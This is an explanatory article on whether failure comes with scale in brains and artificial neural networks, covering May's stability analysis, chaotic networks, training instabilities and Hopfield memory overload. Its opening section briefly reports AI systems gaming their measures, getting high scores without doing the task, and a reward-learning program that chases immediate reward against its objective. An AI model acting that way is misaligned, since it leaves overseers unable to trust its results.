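# Whether failure is an unavoidable side effect of scale in brains and artificial neural networks

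## What it means to say that failure comes with scale

The claim that failure comes with scale holds that any learning system will go wrong in lasting and recognisable ways once it is large and densely connected enough. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and people suffer from psychosis, depression, addiction and epilepsy. The largest artificial neural networks have a trillion or more adjustable numbers, and they state falsehoods fluently, misread slightly altered images and sometimes get a high score without doing the task it was meant to measure. Size and interconnection may be the cause, since brains and these networks have little else in common. On this view, engineers cannot build a large AI without pathologies, just as evolution could not produce a human brain without mental illness.

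The claim concerns failure modes, which are recurring, recognisable ways in which a system goes wrong, as opposed to single mistakes. For example, a clerk might swap the day and month in every American date. The best-known failure mode of AI systems that produce text is hallucination, in which the system makes a plausible but false statement. The word comes from psychiatry, but here it does not mean a perceptual experience.

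Writers on artificial life, AI safety and psychiatry have made versions of the claim that failure comes with scale. Sinapayen (2021) opens *Perspective*, an essay on artificial life, with "Complex systems fail." In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) argue that the human mind's adaptive machinery is prone to disorders, so an artificial general intelligence that aims at similar functions may be prone to them too. One of their examples is a program that learns from rewards and, much like an addict, keeps repeating whatever gives an immediate reward, even when this works against its long-term objective. *Genomic Variation, Evolvability, and the Paradox of Mental Illness* describes a group of theories that treat mental illness as a "Faustian bargain", in which a complex brain brings a risk of mental illness because complex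 systems are "intrinsically and irreducibly hazardous". It adds that these theories lack empirical support.

These arguments are not strictly about size. Behzadan and colleagues argue from similar function, and the bargain theories are based on evolutionary history. Much depends on the word "complex", and even a tiny system can be complex. Biologists have mapped all the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, but according to *The levels problem in psychopathology*, they cannot tell from the map which neurons are central or how the circuit works as a whole. A system can also be hard to analyse without failing. Behzadan and colleagues begin from the point that AI is becoming too complex for formal proofs of safe behaviour, which limits what engineers can guarantee.

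### Networks, training and scaling laws

A neural network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by a connection weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ produces

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where b is a constant and f is a fixed function, for example one that turns every negative total into zero. A large weight lets one unit affect another strongly, and a weight of zero cuts the link. The weights and constants together are the network's parameters.

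Training sets a network's weights. A training algorithm repeatedly feeds examples through the network, measures the error in the output and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. Nobody writes down the rules that the network ends up following. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a network that processes images, where the early layers might learn to detect edges while deeper layers combine edges into faces.

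A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. After training on text prediction alone, it is a base model, which continues a document but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training then shapes how it answers, for example through human ratings or automatic scoring. Mistral Large 4 is a recent example of how much this stage can change a model. The French company Mistral previewed it in October 2026 and released the weights three weeks later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the company did more reinforcement learning in between, a form of training that rewards good results. The model's score on a test of coding tasks rose from 28% to 41%, while its size stayed at one trillion parameters.

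A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a network's average error to its size and training. For language models a common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the remaining constants from the data. If α is 0.3, a tenfold increase in N halves the middle term. E remains however large N and D become, because some text is unpredictable. For example, no model can reliably predict the digits that follow "my phone number is". Scaling laws therefore describe a steady improvement in average prediction error towards a limit, but they don't describe any particular failure mode. A model that gets better at predicting text full of a popular misconception may repeat the misconception more faithfully.

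Brains broadly resemble these networks. Neurons influence one another through connections called synapses, experience changes the strength of the synapses, and abilities depend on many cells acting together. The *International AI Safety Report* describes artificial networks as only "loosely inspired" by brains. This caution is reasonable because the two differ in important ways. For example, chemicals called neuromodulators can change what a neuron in a brain does while the wiring stays the same.

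### Kinds of scale

The closest counterpart in the brain to a model's parameter is a synapse, so comparing Mistral Large 4's trillion parameters with the brain's 86 billion neurons wrongly makes the model look larger. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* puts the number of spines, the small outgrowths on which neurons receive many of their synapses, at around 100 trillion in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. By that count, the cortex alone has about a hundred times as many connections as the model has parameters.

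Published counts of neurons in the human brain are less certain than they look. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the figure of 86 billion to four brains, all from men. Their mean was 86.1 billion and their standard deviation 8.1 billion, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 73 to 99 billion for the average in men. The only other count Goriely found, from the brains of five elderly women, averaged 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, has since defended the familiar figure, although the lower count came from Lent's own group. The dispute doesn't affect the loose claim that the brain is large, but it matters to anyone who wants to relate a modest difference in neuron number to a difference in illness.

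Artificial networks pose another difficulty, since many of them use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Two people can rank the same models differently by size, and both be right, if one counts total parameters and the other counts active ones. Mistral listed 49 billion active parameters for the preview of its trillion-parameter model, and Stanciuc lists 52 billion for the released version. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, and a total of 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, a later Chinese model.

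"Scale" can in fact refer to at least five quantities.

| Kind of scale | What it measures | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Neurons, or nodes in an artificial network | 302 in the roundworm, tens of billions in a human |
| Connections per unit | Links that one unit has with others | About 30,000 synapses on one large cortical neuron |
| Input dimension | Separate numbers that describe one input | 3 million for a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels |
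| Amount of training | Examples, rewards or experience | Three more weeks of reinforcement learning for Mistral Large 4 |
| Task length | Steps or working time that a task needs | A program that takes a skilled person 12 hours to write |

These quantities do not always rise together. Among the five brains in the second count that Goriely examined, the lightest, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. *Of mice and men*, a comparison of human and mouse brain tissue, reports about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre in the human temporal cortex and about 137,600 in the mouse's, but the human neurons have more branches. A finding about "bigger brains" might therefore concern volume, cell number or branching, and each would suggest a different cause.

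Anyone making an argument about "densely connected" systems has to specify whether density means connections per neuron or connectance, which is the fraction of possible connections that exist. The human cortex is dense by the first measure but extremely sparse by the second. If it has 16 billion neurons, about 2.6 × 10²⁰ one-way connections between pairs of them are possible, and 100 trillion spines account for at most about four in every ten million of those. In many artificial networks, by contrast, every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, so the connectance between those layers is 1.

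Task length is the easiest kind of scale to overlook, because it can raise the number of failures while the network stays the same. Suppose a system makes a fatal error on 1% of steps, independently, and never corrects itself. It then fails on 63% of tasks that need a hundred steps. Evaluators now rate AI systems by how long a task, measured in human working time, they complete half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. A newer system may fail as often as its predecessor simply because people give it longer tasks.

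### Four claims inside "unavoidable"

"Unavoidable" is as ambiguous as "scale", and people who agree that failure is unavoidable may be asserting quite different things.

The weakest of them is the existence claim, that every system of a given kind fails on at least one input. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display cannot show one third exactly. A longer display shrinks the error but never removes it. The claim does not specify how often the failure occurs, and it may never occur if nobody enters that input.

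A floor claim is that the failure rate cannot fall below some positive value. Someone who guesses the tosses of a fair coin will be wrong half the time in the long run, whatever method they use. Any floor depends on the mix of inputs, since the same person could guess every toss of a two-headed coin correctly. A positive floor guarantees that failures exist, but failures can exist without the floor being high enough to matter.

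The growth claim is that failures become more frequent or worse as a system grows. Anyone who makes this claim has to specify whether they mean the total number of failures or the rate. For example, a dinner for ten has 45 pairs of guests who might quarrel, and a dinner for twenty has 190. Much of the worry about interconnection comes from this rapid growth in pairs, but the expected number of quarrels can more than quadruple even if the chance that any given pair will quarrel stays the same.

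The last claim, the trade-off claim, is that a failure can be removed only by giving up something else of value. A smoke alarm sensitive enough to catch every fire will also go off for burnt toast, and making it less sensitive risks missing a fire. A language model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. On this claim the failure is avoidable, and the question is whether avoiding it is worth the loss.

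The arguments at the start of this section make different kinds of claim. The Faustian bargain is a trade-off claim. Behzadan and colleagues assert only that AI *may* be prone to disorders, which is weaker than any of the four claims. They also propose treatments, such as retraining in controlled settings and adjusting the reward signals, so they do not regard the disorders as beyond repair. But they warn that repair may involve a trade-off, because deleting harmful experiences from a system's memory might produce worse behaviour than the original fault.

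### Unavoidable is not the same as caused by scale

A failure can be unavoidable for reasons unrelated to size. A child, a committee and a supercomputer would all guess fair coin flips wrong at the same rate. Wallace (2025), in *Hallucination, panic, and exhaustion in embodied cognition*, argues that minds and machines that act in the world are also subject to such failures, because embodied cognition "of any nature and on any scale" is inherently unstable and needs a constant supply of control information. The argument draws on the Data Rate Theorem, a result in control theory that sets the minimum flow of information needed to keep an unstable system on course. If a deviation doubles every second, the controller needs more than one bit per second to contain it. If Wallace is right, shrinking the system would not remove the instability, but a steady enough flow of information might contain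 it. Wallace (2005), in *Entering the blackboard jungle*, also attributed likely failure modes to design rather than the number of parts, in this case to an architecture in which separate processes share a common workspace.

Conversely, scale can cause a failure that a change of design removes. In a village, the name on an envelope is enough to deliver a letter. If the village grows into a city, more letters go astray because more residents share names. Street numbers solve the problem, even as the city keeps growing.

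When small and large models make the same kind of error, observation alone does not always show whether the error is unavoidable or inherited from a common design. *CritICL* (2026), a study of failure modes in language models, favours the second explanation for the patterns it describes. Models from one family usually share their architecture, training pipeline and tokeniser (the component that cuts text into pieces), and a larger model can be more capable while keeping the tendencies these parts produce. The paper offers this as a plausible hypothesis and does not establish the cause.

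### Testing the claim

Anyone who cites a result for the general claim therefore has to specify which of the four claims it supports, for which kind of scale, and under which assumptions. For example, "larger language models hallucinate more" is a growth claim, but "larger" might mean more parameters, more training or longer answers. The claim also assumes that the models were asked the same questions, went through comparable post-training and were equally free to decline to answer. If one of those conditions changes, the claim may become false even though every measurement behind it is still correct.

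Only a mathematical proof can establish that *every* system of some kind must fail, because nobody can examine every system. Such a proof covers only systems that meet its assumptions, and whether a brain or a working AI model meets them is an empirical question. A proof that failures exist also tends to give little information about how often they occur.

Researchers can show that size caused a difference in failures by training networks that differ only in their number of units, which a survey of finished products cannot do. The result applies only to the designs and sizes tested. Records of released AI models come closer to ordinary use, but developers change size, data and post-training all at once, so a rise or fall in failures between releases has many possible causes. These records can still refute the claim that failures always increase with size, because one larger model that fails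 less often on the same test is a counterexample.

Accident investigations can trace a failure step by step through a real organisation or machine, and they sometimes reveal interactions that no designer foresaw. But they start from systems that failed, so without a count of similar systems that ran for years without trouble, they cannot establish a failure rate or show that an accident was inevitable.

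Researchers mostly cannot experiment on brain size, so they rely on natural variation. Species differ greatly in brain size, but they also differ in lifespan, diet and social life. Comparing their disorders is also difficult, since psychiatrists diagnose delusions by listening to patients and have no equivalent method for macaques. Clinical studies avoid that problem by comparing people with each other. They can show that a disorder accompanies unusual connectivity, but the connectivity may have caused the disorder, resulted from it or followed from medication. Because all the patients have human-sized brains, these studies also provide little evidence about what a much larger or smaller brain would do.

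Even strong evidence about brains may not apply to machines. Sinapayen proposes treating the boundary between a system's successes and failures as a fingerprint. Two systems that succeed at the same task but fail on different inputs probably work differently. For example, carefully chosen noise can make an image-recognition network mislabel a photograph of a dog that any person would still recognise, which suggests that the network and people work differently. But a network trained to predict video frames was sensitive to some of the visual illusions that deceive people. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) sets a stricter standard for claims of mental disorder in AI. Researchers should first adapt a theory of the disorder to machines, without presupposing feelings or a body, and then look inside the model for the process the theory describes. They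 need to look inside because a model can produce the words of a depressed patient without any internal process that works as depression does.

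## Proofs about the stability of large, densely connected networks

The best-known mathematical argument that size and dense connections lead to failure comes from ecology. In 1970 Mark Gardner and Ross Ashby published simulations suggesting that communities with many species recover from a disturbance less easily than communities with few. Most ecologists in the middle of the twentieth century had thought the opposite. Gardner and Ashby simulated systems of 4, 7 and 10 randomly connected variables, where each variable would return to its resting level if left alone. The systems tended to be stable when connectance, the share of possible connections that are present, was low. Above a critical connectance they abruptly became unstable, so that even a tiny disturbance would grow.

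A result for ten variables might not hold for ten thousand. In 1972 the physicist Robert May worked out what happens when the number of variables is large, and his answer agreed with the simulations to within about 30% even for four variables. His argument applies to any system of parts that influence one another, including a network of neurons.

### The derivation

May's argument, which Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2015), in *Nonlinear Analogue of the May-Wigner Instability Transition*, restate in modern notation, starts from an equilibrium, a state in which nothing changes. Let xᵢ be the distance of unit i from its equilibrium level. The units may influence one another in complicated ways, but a smooth curve looks straight from close up, so for small disturbances every influence is roughly proportional to the disturbance. Mathematicians call this step linearisation. It gives

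dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … ,

with one term for each of the N units. The left side is the rate at which unit i moves. The term −xᵢ is self-damping, the pull that would bring the unit back if it were alone, and a suitable choice of time unit makes its strength 1. Each number aᵢⱼ is the effect of unit j on unit i.

Suppose two units excite each other, both with strength a. If both start above equilibrium by the same amount x, each changes at the rate −x + ax, or (a − 1)x. The disturbance dies away if a is less than 1 and grows if a is more than 1. If one unit starts above equilibrium and the other equally far below, each pulls the other back toward equilibrium and the disturbance dies away quickly. Both patterns keep their shape as they grow or shrink. A pattern's eigenvalue is the amount the connections add to its growth rate, which is a for the first pattern and −a for the second.

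A network of N units generally has N such patterns, and any disturbance is a mixture of them. Some eigenvalues are complex numbers. Their patterns oscillate, and the real part gives the growth rate. Self-damping subtracts 1 from every growth rate, so the equilibrium is stable only if every eigenvalue has a real part below 1.

Nobody can list every connection in a large ecosystem or brain, so May treated the connections as random. Each possible connection exists with probability C, and its strength comes from a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. For large N, the eigenvalues of such a network fill a disc around zero with a radius of s√(NC). The equilibrium is almost certainly stable if

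s√(NC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side exceeds 1. Many writers call this the May-Wigner condition, because May borrowed methods that the physicist Eugene Wigner had developed for the energy levels of heavy nuclei.

The square root appears because each unit has about NC inputs, and the positive and negative ones partly cancel. In the same way, the gap between heads and tails is typically around 10 after 100 coin tosses and around 100 after 10,000.

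With N = 100, C = 0.1 and s = 0.3, the left side is 0.95, so the network should be stable. If N doubles to 200, the left side rises to 1.34 and the network becomes unstable. For neurons with 10,000 inputs each, s would have to stay below 0.01, a hundredth of the strength of self-damping. In large networks, the shift from stability to instability is also abrupt. The relative width of the zone between almost certain stability and almost certain instability shrinks as N^(−2/3), so it is a hundredth as large in a network with a thousand times as many units.

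### What has to be large

May's result concerns how typical random networks behave as they grow. It does not prove that every large network is unstable, and exceptions are easy to construct. For example, if influence only passes forwards through a network, with no loops, all the eigenvalues of the connection matrix are zero and the equilibrium is stable at any size.

N and C appear in the condition only as a product, the average number of inputs per unit, so doubling the number of units leaves the condition unchanged if C halves. In *Complexity vs Stability in Small-World Networks*, Sinha likewise found in simulations that the largest eigenvalue of random networks levelled off as the networks grew, when the number of links per unit stayed fixed. The human cortex therefore gains little protection from its extremely low connectance, since its neurons still have thousands of inputs each.

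The strength limit also depends on what counts as a unit. Gray and Robinson (2013), in *Stability constraints on large-scale structural brain networks*, model the brain as a network of neural populations, such as cortical areas. The maps of animal cortex they cite have fewer than 100 populations, but 20 to 40% of the possible connections exist. With 100 populations and 30% of possible connections present, May's condition would allow s to reach about 0.18, far above the limit for individual neurons with 10,000 inputs. A claim that the brain is near or beyond the threshold is therefore incomplete without a definition of the units.

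May also assumed that all units return to equilibrium at the same rate, but this assumption has a much smaller effect than those about excitation and connection strength. Stone (2018), in *The feasibility and stability of large complex biological networks*, showed that the eigenvalues do not form a disc in ecosystems where a species' growth depends on its density. Even so, the full system is stable if the random interactions alone are stable and every species has a positive equilibrium.

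### Inhibition and weaker synapses

Nine years before May's paper, J. S. Griffith studied the stability of brain-like networks. If neurons only excite one another, activity tends either to die out or to spread until every neuron fires. Griffith argued that inhibition or large-scale structure in the wiring allows a network to hold an intermediate level of activity.

May's random networks unrealistically allow a single unit to excite some of its targets and inhibit others. In the usual model, a neuron can do only one of the two. Rajan and Abbott (2006), in *Eigenvalue Spectra of Random Matrices for Neural Networks*, calculated the eigenvalues for networks that respect this rule. Most still lay in a disc, but a few fell outside it, and these outliers did not seem to vanish as the network grew. They disappeared when the excitatory and inhibitory strengths on each neuron summed to zero. The radius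 of the disc then depended only on the spread of the synaptic strengths. Strengthening all excitation and inhibition by matching amounts had no effect on stability.

The balance has to be precise, however. If excitation exceeds inhibition on average, the same calculation gives one eigenvalue equal to the number of inputs times the average excess per connection. This eigenvalue grows with the number of inputs rather than its square root, because a consistent excess does not cancel. With 10,000 inputs per neuron, an average excess of 0.0001 per connection reaches the limit of 1. An average excess of inhibition does not cause this problem, because it makes the eigenvalue negative.

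Real wiring can be harder to stabilise than these formulas suggest. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes a simulation based on the mapped connections of the fruit fly brain. When inhibitory and excitatory synapses had equal strength, the average firing rate climbed to nearly 100 spikes per second within a second. Strengthening inhibition relative to excitation greatly reduced firing, but the model remained unstable across the tested range of inhibitory strengths, from a tenth of the excitatory strength to 100 times as strong. This early model used one strength setting for all excitatory synapses, so the instability may come from missing biology rather than the wiring.

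The most important assumption for the question of scale is that s stays the same as the network grows. In the theory of balanced networks, the synapses of a neuron with K inputs have strength proportional to 1/√K. Then s = g/√K for some constant g, so May's expression s√K equals g, however large K is. A network with a million inputs per neuron is therefore as stable as one with a hundred.

Suppose that half of a neuron's inputs excite it, half inhibit it, and all are active. With 100 inputs of strength 0.1, the total excitation is 5 and the total inhibition is −5. With 10,000 inputs of strength 0.01, the totals are 50 and −50. In both cases the totals nearly cancel, and the random fluctuations around zero are about the same size. The larger network avoids extra instability, but its neurons depend on the cancellation of much larger totals. Such networks can therefore grow safely if their connections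 weaken as they grow and excitation and inhibition stay accurately balanced.

### Modules and small worlds

Ecosystems and brains are not random, so many researchers have asked whether their structure makes them more stable. May suggested that dividing a system into blocks could help. Using Gardner and Ashby's results, May calculated that 12-variable systems with a connectance of 15% were almost never stable, but that 35% were stable if the same number of connections lay inside three separate blocks of four variables. This gain depends on the blocks being tiny, because the average number of inputs per variable is the same in both arrangements and the stability condition for large N therefore does not distinguish between them.

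Another candidate is the small-world network, in which most links join neighbours and a few long links provide shortcuts. Sinha built such networks by arranging units in a ring and rewiring a fraction of the links at random. In 1,000 simulated networks for each setting, with up to 1,000 units, the threshold stayed at the value May's condition predicts, though the transition became more gradual. With a fixed number of links per unit, the most regular rings slowly became less stable as they grew, while random networks did not.

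Gray, Robinson and Fung reached the opposite conclusion in *Impact of Stability on Random and Small-World Brain Networks*, using a model based on brain physiology. Their random networks were stable only if npg < 1, where n is the number of components, p the probability of a connection and g its gain, but the stability limit of their small-world networks did not depend on n. Sinha's model also differed in its link strengths, which were random and could be positive or negative, whereas the npg condition is what one would expect if all gains had the same positive value and so did not cancel. Even a random network can grow without becoming less stable if the number of links per component, np, stays constant. The studies may therefore disagree partly because their models hold different things fixed.

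Modules, groups with many links inside them and few between them, have similarly mixed effects on stability. Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016), in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, found that modules moderately improve stability for particular parameters, while the reverse arrangement greatly reduces it. *Modular networks with hierarchical organization* (2009) reports that more modules and more levels of hierarchy tend to reduce stability. It explains the prevalence of modules in nature as a compromise between stability, the resources links require and the speed of communication.

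In Sinha (2008), *From Network Structure to Dynamics and Back Again*, the compromise between short routes, few links and stability depends on hubs, units with many more links than most. A star, in which every unit attaches to one central hub, has short routes and few links, but disturbances grow faster as the hub gains links. On this account, dividing the network into modules, each a smaller star, makes it more stable than a single large star, though not necessarily more stable than a random network.

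A network's structure can affect its stability even when it has no recognisable shape. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* found that May's condition could not predict the stability of real food webs. The interactions between species in these webs are not independent, since a predator gains from the prey it harms, and most are weak while a few are strong. Sinha adds that ecosystems formed gradually. In a model where units joined or left one at a time, and only stable networks survived each change, larger networks were *more* robust and less prone to big cascades of extinctions. A proof that size destabilises networks assembled in one random draw may therefore get the direction of the effect wrong for networks with a history of selection, such as brains and trained artificial networks.

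### Life beyond the threshold

May's analysis covers only small disturbances around one equilibrium, so it doesn't show what an unstable network does next. Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko studied a nonlinear version that covers the whole range of possible states. They found that a large system has one equilibrium on average below the threshold, but that the average number grows exponentially with N above it. In the simplest version of the model, 100 units with coupling at twice the critical strength have roughly 90 trillion equilibria, the vast majority of them probably unstable. A system with an unstable equilibrium doesn't necessarily die, because its parts may persist in a regular cycle or in irregular fluctuations.

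In 1988 Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers analysed a network of model neurons with random connections. Each neuron responds to its inputs along an S-shaped curve that levels off, so activity cannot grow for ever. The connection strengths have a spread of g/√N, where N is the number of neurons. Dividing by √N weakens the connections as the network grows, which removes the effect of size. Activity fades to silence when g is below 1, but a very large network becomes chaotic when g passes 1. Its activity still follows fixed rules, but two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different activity. *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks* (2024) explains that the transition is controlled by the gain, or how strongly an input drives a neuron, and that the chaos comes from disorder in the connections.

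Later work has extended the result beyond this idealised network. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), the same transition occurs in networks with several subpopulations and sparse connections, if the neurons' responses meet certain conditions. It also occurs in networks of spiking neurons if their synapses are slow enough compared with the time between spikes. *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks* (2015) found a similar transition when separate populations interact. It also found that large networks have no such threshold if the response curve is sharp enough, because they are chaotic at every gain, however low.

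Larger networks have more chaos in total, but not more relative to their size. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) derives the full set of rates at which small differences between states grow or shrink in the 1988 model. The number of growing patterns rises in proportion to N, so the fraction of patterns that grow stays the same. Chaos still begins at g = 1 in a network of any large size.

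Whether passing the threshold is a failure depends on what happens when activity reaches a limit. In one set of simulations that Sinha describes, a unit dropped out permanently whenever its activity fell to zero. Losses rose with the number of units, the connectance and the interaction strength, as May's condition predicts. The number of survivors did not depend on the starting size, so when two networks of size N joined, the combined network shrank back to N. Permanent removal makes sense for a species, which is extinct once it has no members, but not for a neuron, which can fall silent and fire again a moment later.

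Too much stability is also a drawback, because a disturbance may be useful information. If s√(NC) is 0.5, even the slowest patterns fade at half the rate of an isolated unit's activity. At 0.95, they can last twenty times as long as in an isolated unit, which gives the network more time to combine an input with later ones. *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) cites research in which information processing works best close to the onset of chaos. Gray and Robinson cite measurements that suggest the brain operates close to instability, which would allow flexible behaviour. However, models link some instabilities to epileptic seizures. If the brain does operate there, its flexibility comes with a risk, which arises from its operating point and not directly from its number of neurons.

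In *Stability of large complex systems*, Hastings distinguishes Lyapunov stability, which concerns disturbances to a system's state (such as jolting a table), from structural stability, which concerns changes to the system itself (such as slightly shortening one of the table's legs). In random-matrix models with what Hastings considers reasonable assumptions about interaction strength, Lyapunov stability increases with complexity while structural stability decreases. This result comes from a short conference abstract, so it deserves less weight than the published derivations. It is still relevant to any network that learns, because learning continually changes the network's connections.

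### Exploding signals in artificial networks

Many artificial networks pass signals forwards through layers without loops, so they would count as stable under May's test at any size. But they have a closely related problem, which is that signals can grow or shrink with each layer. If each unit has K inputs and the weights have a spread of s, a layer multiplies the typical size of a signal by roughly s√K, ignoring the effect of the units' response function. Over 100 layers, a factor of 1.1 per layer compounds to about 13,800, and a factor of 0.9 to about 0.00003. Training sends information about errors backwards through the same layers as gradients, numbers that determine how to adjust each weight, and these can explode or vanish in the same way. If they explode, one adjustment may be large enough to undo earlier learning.

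Engineers usually prevent this by choosing random initial weights with a spread proportional to 1/√K, the same scaling that stabilises balanced networks. This keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer. Training then changes the weights, so engineers also use normalisation, which rescales signals to a standard size as they pass through the network. They also use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so give the original signal a direct path through the whole network.

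Changing that path can bring the problem back. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained language models that replaced the single residual path with four parallel streams, mixed at every layer using learned weights. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the mixing steps together amplified signals by up to about 3,000 times, and the training error jumped unexpectedly after about 12,000 steps. The researchers then forced each mixing step to take weighted averages of the streams. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, even when the averaging is repeated, so mixing over many layers no longer makes signals grow out of control. The maximum amplification fell to about 1.6, above the theoretical limit of 1 because the software only approximated the constraint. Training took 6.7% longer, and the model did better than the unconstrained version on most tests.

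Large models still run into trouble during training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, lists how often each training run had to go back to an earlier saved version, usually after a sudden jump in error (a loss spike).

| Model's total parameters | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 43 | 3.9 |
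| 32 billion | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36 billion | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375 billion, first phase | 29 | 13.8 |
| 375 billion, second phase | 11 | 4.6 |

The largest model was the least stable, but instability did not rise steadily with size. The 7-billion model needed more than three times as many rollbacks as the 32-billion one, even though both were trained on the same data in the same order. The 375-billion model has only 23 billion active parameters, which makes it smaller than the 32-billion one by that measure. It also had different training data, so *K2-Horizon* cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of data and design.

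Small models can also collapse during training. *MSign* (2026) studied four models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters, and in each one, gradients exploded just before training failed. A modified training algorithm prevented the collapse in all four. The evidence linking instability to depth is clearer. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) varied the architecture and training settings of models of molecules to find the cause of their loss spikes. Models with fewer than 10 layers had none, and spikes seemed to become more likely as depth increased. Starting with smaller random weights did not help. Much smaller adjustments at each training step prevented the spikes, but slowed learning and raised the final error.

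Other remedies require less computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes loss spikes in the training of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, even though they already used the averaging constraint from Xie and colleagues. The spikes accompanied extreme values in layers that send each piece of text to a few specialised subnetworks. Going back to a saved version of the model helped only temporarily. The developers then capped the extreme values and used a slightly older copy of the network to choose the subnetworks when a spike occurred. The second measure added about 20% to training time while it was active, but almost nothing overall. Neither measure harmed the models' performance. *DeepSeek-V4* leaves open why the two measures work, so there is no proof that they will also work for larger models.

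## Models of memory overload and damage in densely connected networks

A network can be stable in May's sense and still fail by settling into the wrong state. The usual model of this kind of failure is the Hopfield network, in which every unit connects to every other and each memory is a stable pattern of activity. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) showed that very simple neurons could together complete a memory from a fragment, much as a person might recall a whole article from one author's name and the year.

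In the simplest version, each unit is either on (+1) or off (−1). To store a pattern, the storage rule compares every pair of units. If both have the same value in the pattern, the weight between them goes up by 1, and if they have opposite values, it goes down by 1. For patterns a, b, c and so on, the weight between units i and j is therefore

Tᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ + cᵢcⱼ + …

Every pattern changes every weight, so no connection belongs to a single memory. Recall starts from a fragment or a rough copy of a pattern. The units then update one at a time, in random order. Each adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total is positive or off if it is negative. Hopfield showed that every switch lowers a quantity called the energy, so the network must eventually stop changing. The stored patterns are low points of the energy, and recall settles into a nearby one.

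### False memories

The landscape also has valleys that nobody put there. The total input to unit i is roughly

aᵢA + bᵢB + cᵢC + … ,

where A is the overlap between the current state and pattern a, meaning the number of units that match minus the number that don't. Suppose the network holds three random patterns, and each unit takes the value it has in at least two of them. This majority state matches each pattern on about three quarters of the N units, so all three overlaps are about N/2. The input to each unit is then N/2 times (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ), which has the same sign as the majority value. No unit switches, so the mixture is stable even though nobody stored it.

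Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, illustrated this with three memories, "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey". The network can produce a fourth, "Walter, grey". Two of the memories contain Walter, while white and black cancel out, so the colour comes from the third memory. Such false memories are typically less stable than real ones, but they are not rare. When Hopfield stored 5 patterns in 30 units and started the network from random states, about 85% of trials ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, and 10% ended in a stable state with no obvious meaning. The remaining 5% ended very close to a stored pattern.

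### Overload

False memories appear even in a lightly loaded network. Overload is more serious because the real memories stop being stable. Suppose a network is exactly in pattern a. Its overlap with a is N, which pushes each unit towards its correct value. Its overlap with any other random pattern is typically around √N, like the gap between heads and tails after N coin tosses. With p patterns, the interference from the others adds up to about √(Np), so the push towards the correct value is √(N/p) times as strong as the typical interference.

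Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated that very large networks can recall random patterns up to a limit of about 0.138 patterns per neuron. At that load, the input pushing a neuron toward its correct state is about 2.7 times the typical interference from other patterns, and the interference outweighs it in roughly one neuron in 280. Each of those neurons then sends misleading input to all the others. Below the limit these errors soon stop spreading, but above it they spread until the network ends up far from the stored pattern.

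Hopfield had found a similar limit by simulation. In a network of 100 units with 5 patterns, recall was almost always exact. With 15 patterns, about half led to states with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest led to quite different states. With 500 patterns, none was stable, so overload destroys old memories along with new ones.

A network of 1,000 neurons can hold about 138 random patterns, and one of 10,000 can hold about 1,380. Storing 200 patterns would overload the smaller network but use less than 15% of the larger one's capacity. Overload depends on the ratio of patterns to neurons, so adding enough neurons prevents it if the number of patterns stays the same. If the number of patterns grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the larger network is no closer to overload than the smaller one.

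Denser connections also raise capacity, because with K inputs per unit the correct push is K and the interference is only about √(Kp). Hopfield tested this by making every connection one-way, which halves the number of inputs. The ratio of push to interference fell by a factor of about √2, as expected, and errors became more common.

These limits assume random patterns, and similar patterns interfere more. In a network of 100 units storing 8 patterns, Hopfield found that two patterns usually both survived if they differed on 30 units, but often merged into one if they differed on only 10. A brain that stores many similar experiences could therefore begin to confuse them well before reaching the theoretical limit, unless it first recodes them to be more distinct.

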